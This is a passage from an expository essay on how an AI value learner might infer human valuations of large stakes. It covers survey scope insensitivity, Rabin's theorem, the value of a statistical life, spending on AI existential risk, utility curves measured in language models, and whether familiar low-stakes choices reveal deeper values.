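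Flat answers don't help either. Suppose a man would pay $10 to save 10 lives and $27.54 to save 1,000. A power curve with an exponent of 0.22 and a logarithmic curve with s at about 0.82 both pass through these points. They differ most clearly in the middle, where the power curve predicts that he would pay $16.60 to save 100 lives and the logarithmic curve predicts $18.65. A survey the size of the bird survey would probably be too small to detect that difference, even though one curve gives an acceptable risk of 14 percent and the other 61 percent.

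A much larger survey could separate these two curves, but it couldn't exclude a third that matches the power curve up to 1,000 lives and then goes flat, or a fourth that turns upwards there instead. Going from 1,000 lives to eight billion takes almost seven tenfold steps, more than twice as many as the records cover. The learner has to assume that people follow the same rule outside the records as within them. Some explanations for flat answers are reasons to doubt that assumption. For example, if people judge a number by its rank among the numbers they remember, the curve goes flat above the largest number they remember.

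### Counting the dead or counting the survivors

The designers also have to choose what the curve measures, and this can matter more than its shape. So far v has measured deaths. A reward function could just as well measure the number of people alive. If the machine does nothing, 7.999 billion people remain. If it acts, there are eight billion with probability 1 − p and none with probability p. With u as the value of the people alive and u(0) = 0, the largest acceptable risk becomes

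p = [u(8 billion) − u(7.999 billion)] ÷ u(8 billion).

| Value curve | Acceptable risk, counting deaths | Acceptable risk, counting survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Power | 14% | about 1 in 36,000 |
| Logarithmic | 61% | about 1 in 182,000 |
| Bounded | 63% | practically zero |

The straight line gives the same answer whether it is applied to deaths or to survivors. The other curves lead to recklessness when applied to deaths, because the last few billion deaths add little to the harm. The same formulas lead to extreme caution when applied to survivors. The last million people then add little to the value of the whole population, so saving them can't justify much risk to everyone else.

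Flat valuations therefore don't by themselves make a machine careless or careful with human lives. Survey questions are usually about a number saved or lost, which suggests that designers should fit the curve to changes. But the survey answers don't settle whether a reward function for the whole world should also start from zero at every decision. Economists have argued over the same choice for money.

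### Rabin's theorem about small and large bets

In *expected utility theory*, the standard economic account of choice under risk, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last, she will turn down some bets that would make money on average. Economists have long used this to explain why people dislike risk. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that it can't explain this dislike when the stakes are small.

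Suppose a woman would turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 however rich she was, as plenty of people would. Suppose also that she maximises the expected utility of her total wealth, and that an extra dollar is never worth more to her than the one before. Rabin proves that she must then also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain $1 billion.

Cox and Sadiraj give a shorter proof of a slightly weaker result, with a loss of $1,680, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*. Because she refuses the small bet, the $110 gain can't be worth more to her than the $100 loss. The dollars she might gain are therefore worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as the dollars she might lose. Since the value of a dollar never rises as she gets richer, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. She would refuse the bet at any level of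 wealth, so the value of a dollar must fall by at least 1/11 with every additional $210.

Now divide any gain, however large, into blocks of $210. Measured in dollars at their present value to her, the whole gain is worth at most

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310.

For losses, the blocks become more valuable as she gets poorer, each worth at least 1.1 times the one above it. Eight blocks come to $1,680, and losing them costs her at least

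210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,400.

Losing $1,680 is therefore worse for her than any gain could be good.

The result holds even if the person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. Suppose someone with $90,000 would turn down an even bet to lose $100 or gain $125 whenever he had less than $100,000. Rabin calculates that he will also refuse to risk $600 for an even chance of $36 billion, whatever his tastes above $100,000, as long as extra dollars don't become more valuable to him as he gets richer.

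The same proof works for lives if we replace total wealth with the number of people alive. Suppose an official refuses a plan with an even chance of losing 100 lives or saving 110, and would refuse it at any population size. If a learner explains her refusal by a value curve over the number of people alive, it must conclude that she would also refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 lives or saving billions. Her first refusal is ordinary caution, but she would surely deny that her values imply the second, which would be monstrous.

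In the eight-billion example, small choices left the large-scale answer almost completely open, but in Rabin's case they lead to a definite and absurd one. He concludes that caution about modest bets has nothing to do with the diminishing value of money. A learner should therefore attribute much of the curvature in small choices to the planner. But this requires the normative assumption that nobody sensible would refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of a billion. That assumption is easy to accept for money.

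### Replies to Rabin

Rabin's preferred explanation is *loss aversion*, people's tendency to mind a loss from their present position more than they welcome an equal gain. It also fits a puzzle from the economist Paul Samuelson, whose colleague refused a bet with equal chances of losing $100 and gaining $200. A hundred such bets would earn $5,000 on average, with a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money, and almost anyone would take them. A loss-averse person can reasonably refuse the single bet and accept the hundred.

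Cox and Sadiraj object that Rabin has refuted only one version of expected utility theory, in which utility depends on total wealth. If utility depends on the amount won or lost, every bet starts from zero, and we learn nothing more about the utility curve when a person refuses the same bet at other levels of wealth. In their example, a person's utility is 0.9y + 0.1 for amounts y below $1, including losses, and y^0.9 for larger gains. This person always refuses to risk losing $100 to win $110, but would risk losing $1,680 to win $3,412, which is quite sensible.

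The reply is mathematically sound, and it shows that the result depends heavily on whether the curve measures totals or changes. But it doesn't help a learner that adds up small decisions into a judgment about the state of the world. If the curve restarts at zero for each choice, choices that are each acceptable on their own can be unacceptable when the same curve is used to evaluate them together.

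Judging outcomes as gains and losses doesn't always avoid absurd results either. Suppose that, for any x above 100, someone prefers a sure gain of x dollars to an even chance of gaining x − 100 or x + 110 dollars. All the outcomes are gains, so loss aversion is irrelevant, but Cox and Sadiraj show that the same argument applies. This person would take $6,000 for certain over an even chance of $4,000 or a larger sum, no matter how large. The argument also covers cumulative prospect theory, once Cox and Sadiraj adjust the odds for how that theory weights probabilities. They leave open whether real people choose this way.

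Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, extend Rabin's argument to a wide range of other theories. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, object that this extension relies on an unrealistic assumption about how people treat the other risks in their lives.

Bleichrodt and colleagues ran an experiment to find out why people refuse small, favorable bets. They offered 77 students in Rotterdam a 50-50 bet to lose €10 or gain €11, and 88 percent refused. The students' utility was linear for such small sums, so diminishing value explained none of the refusals. When the researchers adjusted the odds for how each student weighted the probabilities of gains and losses, 87 percent still refused.

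The researchers then described the same final amounts in two ways. When one possible result appeared as a loss from money the students had already received, 78 percent chose the safe option. When the results appeared only as gains, 62 percent did. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of the paradox. The experiment shows that the description matters, but most students still chose the safe option when no result was described as a loss. The researchers attribute this to pessimism about the probability of gains, which is plausible, though the gap between 78 and 62 percent isn't strong evidence that loss aversion explains everything else.

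Rabin's argument also weakens the suggestion that designers could use lottery tickets as a reward of known value. That method works only if people maximise expected utility. Rabin points out that such people would hardly mind risk with prizes of $10 or $20, so experimenters wouldn't need the tickets. If people are cautious even with prizes that small, they aren't maximising expected utility, and the tickets may not have the value that designers assume. If people paid less than twice as much for two tickets as for one, a learner couldn't tell whether they compress amounts or misjudge probabilities.

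### The value of a statistical life

Governments already use small choices to put a price on large losses of life. An example in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, shows how this works. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 to reduce their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. We would then expect one fewer death in the group, and together they would pay $10 million. This total is the *value of a statistical life*, or

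value of a statistical life = average payment ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million.

The value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. EPA stresses that it isn't what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death. Most of the evidence comes from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, and some comes from surveys and from purchases of smoke detectors and car safety features. EPA recommends using $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis, regardless of people's age or income. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current figure of $14.2 million, which the department updates as prices and incomes rise.

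This method avoids the difficulty in the bird survey because nobody has to judge how much worse a million deaths are than a thousand. Each person puts a value only on their own safety, and the agency adds up the results. Eight billion statistical lives are then worth 8,000 times as much as one million, so a machine using this method would accept a risk of extinction of up to 1 in 8,000 to save one million lives.

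A reasonable argument supports that answer. If one million of the world's eight billion people are going to die and nobody knows which, each person has a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying. Each person's chance is the same if the machine acts with a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing everyone. Someone who cared only about their own survival would be indifferent between the two. But a person might also care a lot about whether anyone else is left, and the sum of everyone's payments for their own safety leaves this out. The calculation is linear because the agency adds up those payments, so it doesn't show that anyone's concern for other people is linear.

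Scope insensitivity also affects how people value reductions in risk of different sizes. The calculation gives a stable value per statistical life only if people pay in proportion to the reduction. In the drinking-water survey they did not, and dividing their payments by the risks gives about $945,000 per statistical life for the smallest risk and about $6,300 for the largest.

When people's stated willingness to pay doesn't scale with the size of a risk reduction, most economists would blame the survey. A payment of a few dollars hardly affects a household's budget, so halving the risk reduction should roughly halve what it is worth. This argument works well when the risks are tiny. EPA's regulations typically reduce a person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, which at $10 million per life implies a payment of up to $10,000. For much larger reductions, the implied payments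 would exceed what people have.

### From tiny risks to catastrophes

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the method to the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP every year.

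This first calculation depends on payments staying proportional to the risk up to 1 percent, ten times the top of EPA's usual range. If payments instead grew as the 0.22 power of the risk, someone who would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 would pay only about $457 to remove a risk of 1 percent. Proportional payments would come to $100,000, and the difference is due entirely to the assumed curve.

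Besides the simple multiplication, Jones builds an economic model in which spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no value. The result still depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. In the simple version, removing only a tenth of a 1 percent risk would justify spending about 0.5 percent of GDP a year, rather than the 5 percent justified by removing all of it.

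Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The comparison makes large spending on AI risk seem less strange, but it doesn't confirm the price of $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk would be worth more than 30 percent of a year's GDP, so the country gave up less than a seventh of what the method would allow. We can't tell from one episode whether it would have given up more if necessary or whether people value protection from large risks less than the method implies.

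*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2021) also takes pandemics as its main case. Most economic work on catastrophes treats them as a fall in consumption, the goods and services that people use. Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption and find that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10 percent or more of annual consumption. Deaths weigh heavily because, as the earlier paper *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains, people lose some of their welfare when consumption falls, but those who die lose all of it.

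Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* describes an analysis that treats a pandemic killing 3.5 percent of people as equivalent to a 17.5 percent fall in consumption. This five-to-one ratio is based on the value of a statistical life, which is derived from the value people place on tiny risks. If that value is a poor guide to how bad mass death would be, the ratio is wrong, and so is the estimate of how much it is worth paying to avert the pandemic.

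Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction*, also show that separate valuations don't simply add up when the stakes are large. A society may face five major catastrophes, each worth averting on its own, and yet be right to avert only three. If preventing each one took a quarter of whatever consumption remained, people would have less than a third of their original consumption left after preventing four. Giving up another quarter of that could hurt more than the fifth catastrophe would. A learner that valued each danger separately would miss this, even if each valuation was accurate.

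In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They use it to avoid a different kind of extrapolation, made by some philosophers who argue that governments should prevent catastrophes mainly for the sake of the vast number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so a democratic government can't base its policy on it.

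Suppose a country of 330 million people could reduce the chance that a catastrophe kills all of them by 0.1 percentage points. This would save 330,000 lives on average, worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each. Each citizen's risk of death would fall by 1 in 1,000, which is still about the size of risk that the EPA deals with. The value of a statistical life is therefore more trustworthy for small reductions in the probability of a catastrophe than for Jones's full 1 percent. The weakest part of this calculation is the assumed 0.1-point reduction, because nobody can measure a policy's effect on an event that has never happened.

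The calculation also uses a conservative measure of value. It counts only what present citizens would pay for their own safety, and gives no weight to foreigners, later generations or the survival of humanity as such. This makes it a reasonable lower limit for a government deciding whether to spend more on prevention, but it would be a poor reward function for a machine that must choose between two catastrophes, because one could destroy everything the calculation omits while the other leaves it intact.

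### Value curves measured in language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so questioning one might seem a quick way to estimate the human value curve. Unlike a survey respondent, a model will answer thousands of questions about any number of lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and estimated a utility for each outcome from those choices. They reported that, for different amounts N of the same good, the curve a × ln(N) + b described the models' choices well.

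Mazeika and colleagues used these curves to calculate exchange rates between goods. In one example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Hardly anyone would endorse that rate, which is a good reason not to assume that a model's choices reveal what people care about.

The fitted curve doesn't determine what a model would do in the eight-billion example, because ln(N) has no value at N = 0. We also need to know how much better it is to save one life than none. If that difference is zero, the acceptable risk is 61 percent. If it is 20 times the coefficient a, the acceptable risk is 79 percent.

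The curve is also a flawed measure of how much lives matter to a model, because the utilities partly reflect how reliably the model prefers one outcome to another. Suppose a model valued every life equally but made errors in proportion to the numbers involved. It would confuse one million with two million as often as ten with twenty, and a logarithmic curve could describe its choices well. As with people, one couldn't tell from the choices alone whether the model was making these errors or cared less about each additional life than the last.

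Even a perfectly measured curve would describe the model's choices rather than people's. The model's training data include disaster reports, charity appeals, philosophy and articles about scope insensitivity, and hardly any of these record a person choosing between two numbers of lives. Companies then adjust its answers to fit their own rules and the judgments of hired raters. Researchers could measure how much human compression remains after training by asking people and models the same questions about small numbers. Matching answers would be useful evidence about what models learn from human data, but they wouldn't validate the model's answers about billions of lives, because there are no human choices to compare those with.

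## Does it help to trust only familiar, low-stakes choices?

If people's answers about large numbers are unreliable, a learner could instead study the choices that people make well. *Familiar choices* are simple, repeated, low-stakes decisions whose results the person has experienced, such as which bread to buy or which road to take to work. The learner would assume that people are roughly rational in these choices, learn their values from those choices, and give little weight to the rest of what they do.

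Trusting only familiar, low-stakes choices is a normative assumption, because a person's behaviour doesn't show which of their choices express their values. The assumption could help distinguish pair A from pair B. Suppose the woman who paid $27.54 for 200,000 birds often finds birds tangled in the netting over her fruit bushes, and will spend up to ten minutes freeing one bird and up to twenty freeing two. If the learner assumes that she acts rationally in her garden, it will infer that two birds are worth twice as much to her as one. Her payments for thousands of birds then look like a planner's error, which favours pair A.

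But everything she does in the garden would also fit a value curve that rises in proportion to the number of birds up to ten and then flattens. If that is her curve, her payments might contain no error. So the proposal works only if familiar choices are reliable evidence of values and the values they reveal extend to much larger numbers.

### Short questions about ordinary life

Stuart Armstrong has worked out one version of the proposal, which would combine a person's many small preferences into a single utility function. He starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons in the person's own mind between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The theorem he proved with Mindermann about planners and reward functions doesn't rule out this approach, because it concerns what people do, and partial preferences are part of how they think. Armstrong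 accepts that treating these thoughts as the person's preferences is still a normative assumption.

People have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so someone has to ask them questions, and a question can create a preference that wasn't there before. Armstrong therefore relies on short hypothetical questions that people can answer in their ordinary state of mind, without a long description that might sway them. The learner records how strongly the person holds each preference, groups similar ones, extends each group to cover every possible world, and adds up the weighted results. For example, a fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft.

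Armstrong would allow questions about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell, but would give the answers less weight. Ideas that go together in ordinary life may not go together in such cases. If plants were conscious, for example, they might no longer be what people now mean by plants. He would discount an answer even if the person giving it felt completely certain. If an extreme situation remained ambiguous, he would have the machine treat it as slightly bad in itself, and so avoid it unless other considerations outweighed this.

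He also warns that plenty of data can correct a flawed model, but where data are sparse and unreliable, the model's assumptions dominate the result. Discounting answers about extreme situations leaves even less data about them. The value that the learner puts on a billion lives would then come mostly from the rule its programmers chose for extending everyday preferences. Armstrong at first suggested that standard machine learning could extend them. A reader objected that nobody knows how to extend even a simple wish for happy experiences to every physical system that might have them. Armstrong agreed that the standard methods weren't yet good enough, but he thought the difficulty lay in an earlier step, working out what people's concepts refer to.

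Armstrong points out that people also have very general preferences, such as that nobody should kill everyone, and that these would push the total away from disaster. But killing everyone is about as extreme as situations get, so the discount would weaken this preference too. If the discount cut its weight by 99 percent, from 1,000 to 10, everyday preferences with a combined weight of 20 could outweigh it. Armstrong could exempt preferences that are clear and nearly universal. That seems right, but the learner would then be relying on some judgments about large stakes after all.

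### Which choices economists would set aside

Economists face a similar problem when they advise governments on what is good for people whose own choices are inconsistent. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) separates the options in a choice from its *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect what a person chooses but shouldn't matter to someone deciding on their behalf, such as an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand. Roughly, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If the person sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the method doesn't rank them.

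Suppose a man can pay to rescue either 2,000 puffins or 200,000 gulls. He picks the puffins when he sees photographs and the gulls when he sees a table of numbers, so his choices don't rank either option above the other. Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard choices made when the person was confused or manipulated. Someone who thinks photographs distort judgment will want to discard the choice made with photographs, leaving the gulls first. Someone who thinks tables hide what is at stake will want to discard the choice made with the table, leaving the puffins first.

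Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't settle such disputes. In their example, a person chooses one option a day ahead and the other when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it avoids temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

The familiar-choices assumption would also violate a formal requirement of their method. For any finite set of options, the choices the economist keeps must include at least one made from that set. If the economist removes every choice between saving one billion lives and saving ten billion, it becomes trivially true that the person never chooses either one when the other is available, so each would count as better than the other. The method can exclude choices made in suspect circumstances, but it gives no guidance on a subject if every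 choice about it is excluded.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) argue in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a preference that others should respect, while a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may only reveal that she misunderstands the risk. They list five features that make a choice less trustworthy: the person passively accepts a default, the problem is complex, the person has little experience of it, someone else's marketing influences them, and the consequences come much later.

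Defaults can make people's choices a poor guide to what they want, even when their own money is at stake. At four companies, 25 to 43 percent of new employees were in the retirement plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96 percent when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Such a large difference is hard to explain by what employees wanted for their old age.

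A choice about billions of lives would be complex and new to everyone, and its consequences could last for centuries, so by these standards it deserves very little trust. Everyday choices do much better, but they have a weakness that the online essay *Normative assumptions* helps to show. It argues that judging someone irrational depends largely on a theory of what shouldn't matter to them. If people in a quiet classroom offer more for a product after hearing a high random number, nearly everyone calls it a bias. If people offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them, fewer would call it a bias, and fewer still would if the exchange were broadcast to the world.

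The essay's explanation is that people see their strong emotions and their standing with others as genuine sources of preference, and the classroom involves neither. By that standard, familiar choices are an odd place to look for someone's deepest values. Few people have strong feelings about bread, and most would surely say their horror at human extinction better reflects what they care about.

### Does experience make choices more reliable?

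In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott called the case for experience the *discovered preference hypothesis*. As Beshears and colleagues summarise it, a person's choices are noisy at first, then become systematic without reflecting a full understanding of the situation, and finally become stable and rational. A learner should therefore give most weight to the choices people make after long practice.

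Credit card users, for example, pay four times as much in fees when their accounts are new as they do after several years. Paying a fee, such as a late fee, also lowers the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. The early fees were much more likely to be mistakes that people learned from than a price they thought was fair for paying late, since in that case they would have had no reason to stop.

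People learn far less from others' mistakes than from their own. After Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and wiped out retirement savings that their employees held in company shares, workers at other firms did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers. This is discouraging for large stakes, where people can only study smaller disasters that happened to others.

The best-known experiments on experience concern the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. A learner that observed both prices wouldn't know which to use. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) studied traders in two real marketplaces and found that the effect faded as their experience grew. People without the effect might be more likely to become regular traders, so he also ran an experimental test, and concluded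 that experience played a significant part. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies? The Case of Exogenous Market Experience*, List (2011) addressed this worry more directly by experimentally creating differences in experience that people hadn't chosen, and found that experience alone could remove the effect.

Weakening the effect may take a lot of experience, though. When List repeated a classic experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, the effect was weaker only among people who made eleven or more trades a month in the sports-card market. Researchers disagree about how much repetition alone helps. Jason Shogren and colleagues found no significant gap between buying and selling prices for candy bars and mugs after repeated auctions, but Jack Knetsch and colleagues later argued that the type of auction had produced this result.

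These experiments show that experience can change how people trade, but they don't show that an experienced trader's choices reveal what he valued all along. Plott's hypothesis assumes that people already have a preference to discover. A dealer who no longer minds parting with a mug may have overcome a bias, or he may have lost an attachment to his possessions. The learner can't tell from his trades which happened, just as it couldn't tell pair A from pair B.

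It is also unclear whether experience of this kind would make people more sensitive to scope, because donors who misjudge a donation get no feedback comparable to a trader's lost sale. In the Norwegian oil-spill survey, people who had visited the coast didn't respond more clearly to size than those who hadn't.

### Do people choose better when more is at stake?

One could object that high-stakes choices are more reliable than low-stakes ones, since people take more care over important decisions. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether larger rewards reduce four well-known biases among 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions with no reward for accuracy, then two about a different bias for a bonus. The bonus was either 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30, or 13,000 shillings, which was more than the typical student's monthly income.

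Some questions tested whether students accounted for how rare a condition is. In one, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false alarm to 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8 percent chance of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure. Other students chose which cards to turn over to check an "if P then Q" rule, or solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

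| Task | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus (percentage points) | Improvements the data rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +9.9 | above 18 points |
| Rare conditions, stated as probabilities | 11% | −2.7 | above 4 points |
| Rare conditions, stated as counts with a diagram | 25% | +7.5 | above 18 points |
| Card task, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | above 3 points |
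| Card task, everyday setting | 59% | +2.8 | above 14 points |

Students spent about 39 percent longer on each question when the large bonus was offered, but only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. The fourth bias was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Estimates moved by about half a point for each point of the irrelevant number, whichever bonus was offered. A group of 68 researchers and Harvard students had predicted that performance would improve by about 25 percent with the small bonus, and by another 25 percent with the large one. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that trying harder didn't help them find it.

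So neither high nor low stakes in themselves make people's choices better evidence. When students were competing for the small bonus, most answers were wrong on four of the five tasks in the table. If familiar choices are reliable, repetition and feedback are more likely reasons than low stakes, and the students had little of either.

The experiment can't show whether higher stakes would bring people's valuations closer to their values, because the researchers chose tasks with correct answers. They note that stakes often make a large difference in strategic games and in tasks that involve preferences. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. As the sum grows, people behave more like the purely selfish players in economists' predictions.

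A woman might turn down $1 out of $10 because the split is unfair, but accept $1,000 out of $10,000. Neither choice has to be a mistake, since refusing an unfair split may be worth more than $1 to her but less than $1,000. Her choices over small sums alone would show a learner that she cares about fairness, but not how much she would give up for it.

### Exchange rates for small changes

The same limitation applies to scope, even if familiar choices are perfectly rational. Each one makes a small change to the person's present situation, perhaps a little more safety for a little less money. For small changes,

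change in value ≈ (value of one more unit of x) × Δx + (value of one more unit of y) × Δy,

where Δx and Δy are the changes in the two goods. The person accepts the change if the total is positive. A long record of such choices can reveal the ratio of the two unit values, which is the rate at which the person would exchange one good for the other. It contains very little information about how that rate would change if the amounts were much larger.

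The bounded curve from the eight-billion example, 1 − e^(−n/1 million), shows how little. For small n, it falls below a straight line by a fraction of about n ÷ 2,000,000. Suppose the learner can infer a value from each choice with a random error of 10 percent. Averaging m choices reduces the error to 10 percent divided by √m, so the error is as small as the gap between the curves when

m = (200,000 ÷ n)².

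| Lives at stake in each choice | Gap between the straight line and the bounded curve | Choices needed to make the error as small as the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005% | 400 million |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 4 |

Each time the scope shrinks a hundredfold, the learner needs 10,000 times as many choices. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. A few accurate choices about 100,000 lives would be far more informative than millions of choices about ten lives, but nobody makes choices about 100,000 lives often enough to become familiar with them. Designers who set a stricter standard for reliable data therefore get less information about large stakes.

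An exchange rate can also depend on facts that never vary in ordinary life. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether anything is wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with. Nearly everyone would say no. But a future AI might be able to talk a person into total obedience in ten minutes, and most people would object to that. They approve of the conversation partly because they assume that no one can do this, and a learner that recorded only their approval would miss that assumption.

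In the same way, someone who buys a smoke alarm assumes that if they die, others will raise their children and continue their work, so the purchase doesn't show how much worse a death would be if no one were left.

### Choices about oneself

People's familiar choices are mostly about themselves, their family and their friends. If a man spends $5 a day on coffee and gives $20 a year to charity, a learner that uses only his regular spending will infer that he hardly cares about strangers. That might be true, but he might also vote for more foreign aid and be appalled by the thought of a million people dying, and the learner would have ignored both as unfamiliar.

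Economists have already had this argument about climate change. Households' saving decisions suggest that people discount the future by about 5 percent a year. At that rate, a harm a century from now counts for less than 1 percent of the same harm today. The Stern report on the economics of climate change (2006) instead used 0.1 percent, solely to account for the chance that humanity won't survive. At that rate, the later harm counts for about 90 percent. Beshears and colleagues report that the choice between such rates largely determines which climate policies economists recommend.

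Saving for retirement isn't a good example of a familiar choice, because people get only one attempt at it. Even if someone saved perfectly rationally, her savings would show how she weighs her own spending at 40 against her own spending at 70, not how she weighs her comfort against the lives of people born after her death, which is the trade-off climate policymakers face. She might think it reasonable to be impatient about her own life but wrong to impose that impatience on others.

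### One life at a time

The best argument for trusting familiar choices is that they might show what a single life is worth, without the confusion that large numbers cause. Imagine a nurse who has treated 1,000 emergency patients, one at a time. Her work isn't low-stakes, but it is repeated and she sees the results. She never has to picture 1,000 people at once, so compressed perception and judgment by a typical image can't distort her choices as they distort survey answers. If she works as hard for the last patient as for the first, this suggests that each life matters equally to her. A learner could then multiply the value of one life by the number of lives, and treat as mistakes any answers she gives that barely rise with that number.

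This is a serious argument. The nurse would probably be shocked by the suggestion that her thousandth patient mattered less because she had already saved 999 others. Her reaction is a judgment about number, and she makes it in a setting she knows well.

But the multiplication needs a further premise, that the value of saving one more life is the same however many others the same decision saves. In terms of the value curve,

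v(n + 1) − v(n) = v(1) for every n.

The nurse's record can't confirm this premise, because each of her decisions concerned one life. If her value curve restarts from zero with each decision, as Cox and Sadiraj suggest it might for money, then a bounded curve also predicts that she will treat every patient alike. Her choices therefore can't show whether she would value each additional life less. Evidence for the premise has to come either from choices in which the number of lives varies, which brings back the original problem, or from an argument about whether the values of separate lives can be added up.

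If designers accept the premise, the learner can still use familiar choices to estimate how much one life is worth compared with money or other goods. But those choices add nothing when a machine has to weigh lives against lives. In the eight-billion example, the value of one life cancels out, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 in 8,000 regardless of what the learner inferred about that value from the nurse's choices.

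## Can values for large stakes be reasoned out from values for small ones?

People often know what someone wants without having seen them choose it. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from things that nearly everyone wants, such as staying healthy. If a machine could reason the same way, it might work out what people think about billions of lives, even though no record of their choices covers numbers that large.

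### From a flu vaccination to a catastrophe

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from what he calls the *value generalization problem*. People's behaviour shows only a small part of what they care about, so a learner has to predict the rest. It can predict some of it statistically, as Spotify does when it uses other listeners' habits to predict whether someone will enjoy an unfamiliar band. But an unprecedented catastrophe has no earlier cases to generalise from, and a more powerful machine can influence more outcomes of that kind.

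His solution relies on the fact that people value many things as means to other things. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A learner that also models her beliefs can work out that she wants to avoid the flu and thinks the vaccine will help. In general, an outcome o is worth

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ),

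where r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake and x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes it affects, according to the person's own understanding of the world. The simplest version of the impact term can be rearranged as

Impact(o, x) = [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)].

If avoiding the flu is worth 100 to Miriam, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent, the vaccination is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to her. If she is already immune, it is worth nothing.

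The same reasoning applies to an asteroid strike. A learner that knows Miriam values her health, her children and her work can infer that she would oppose an event that destroyed all three, although she has never made a choice about asteroids. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a normal human attitude to large-scale catastrophe should be "easy to infer". He seems right about which side people would take, and a learner that can infer this is an advance on one that needs a record of similar choices.

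The formula also gives a figure for how strongly Miriam opposes the strike, but it depends on which outcomes are in the sum. Suppose she cares only about her own life, worth 1,000, and her family's lives, worth 3,000 together. Her loss is then 4,000 whether a strike kills a billion people, including her and her family, or all eight billion. If the sum instead includes every person's survival, worth 1 each, the losses are one billion and eight billion. Her vaccination is compatible with either list. The second list produces a linear value curve only because someone has entered each life as a separate item with a fixed value. Reasoning from means to ends can't supply that value, because it has to start from what people want for its own sake.

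The formula is also in tension with de Font-Reaulx's definition of a value as how the person would judge the outcome if they encountered it. Someone who encountered 200,000 dying birds might judge the loss hardly worse than that of 2,000, whatever the sum implies. The learner would then have to decide whether the person's judgment or the sum represents their value. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a similar question, whether a machine should help a man smoke if he does so only because he believes it is harmless. But the smoker can be given the facts, whereas people may know exactly how many birds are dying and still give nearly the same answer for 2,000 as for 200,000.

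### The argument for adding up

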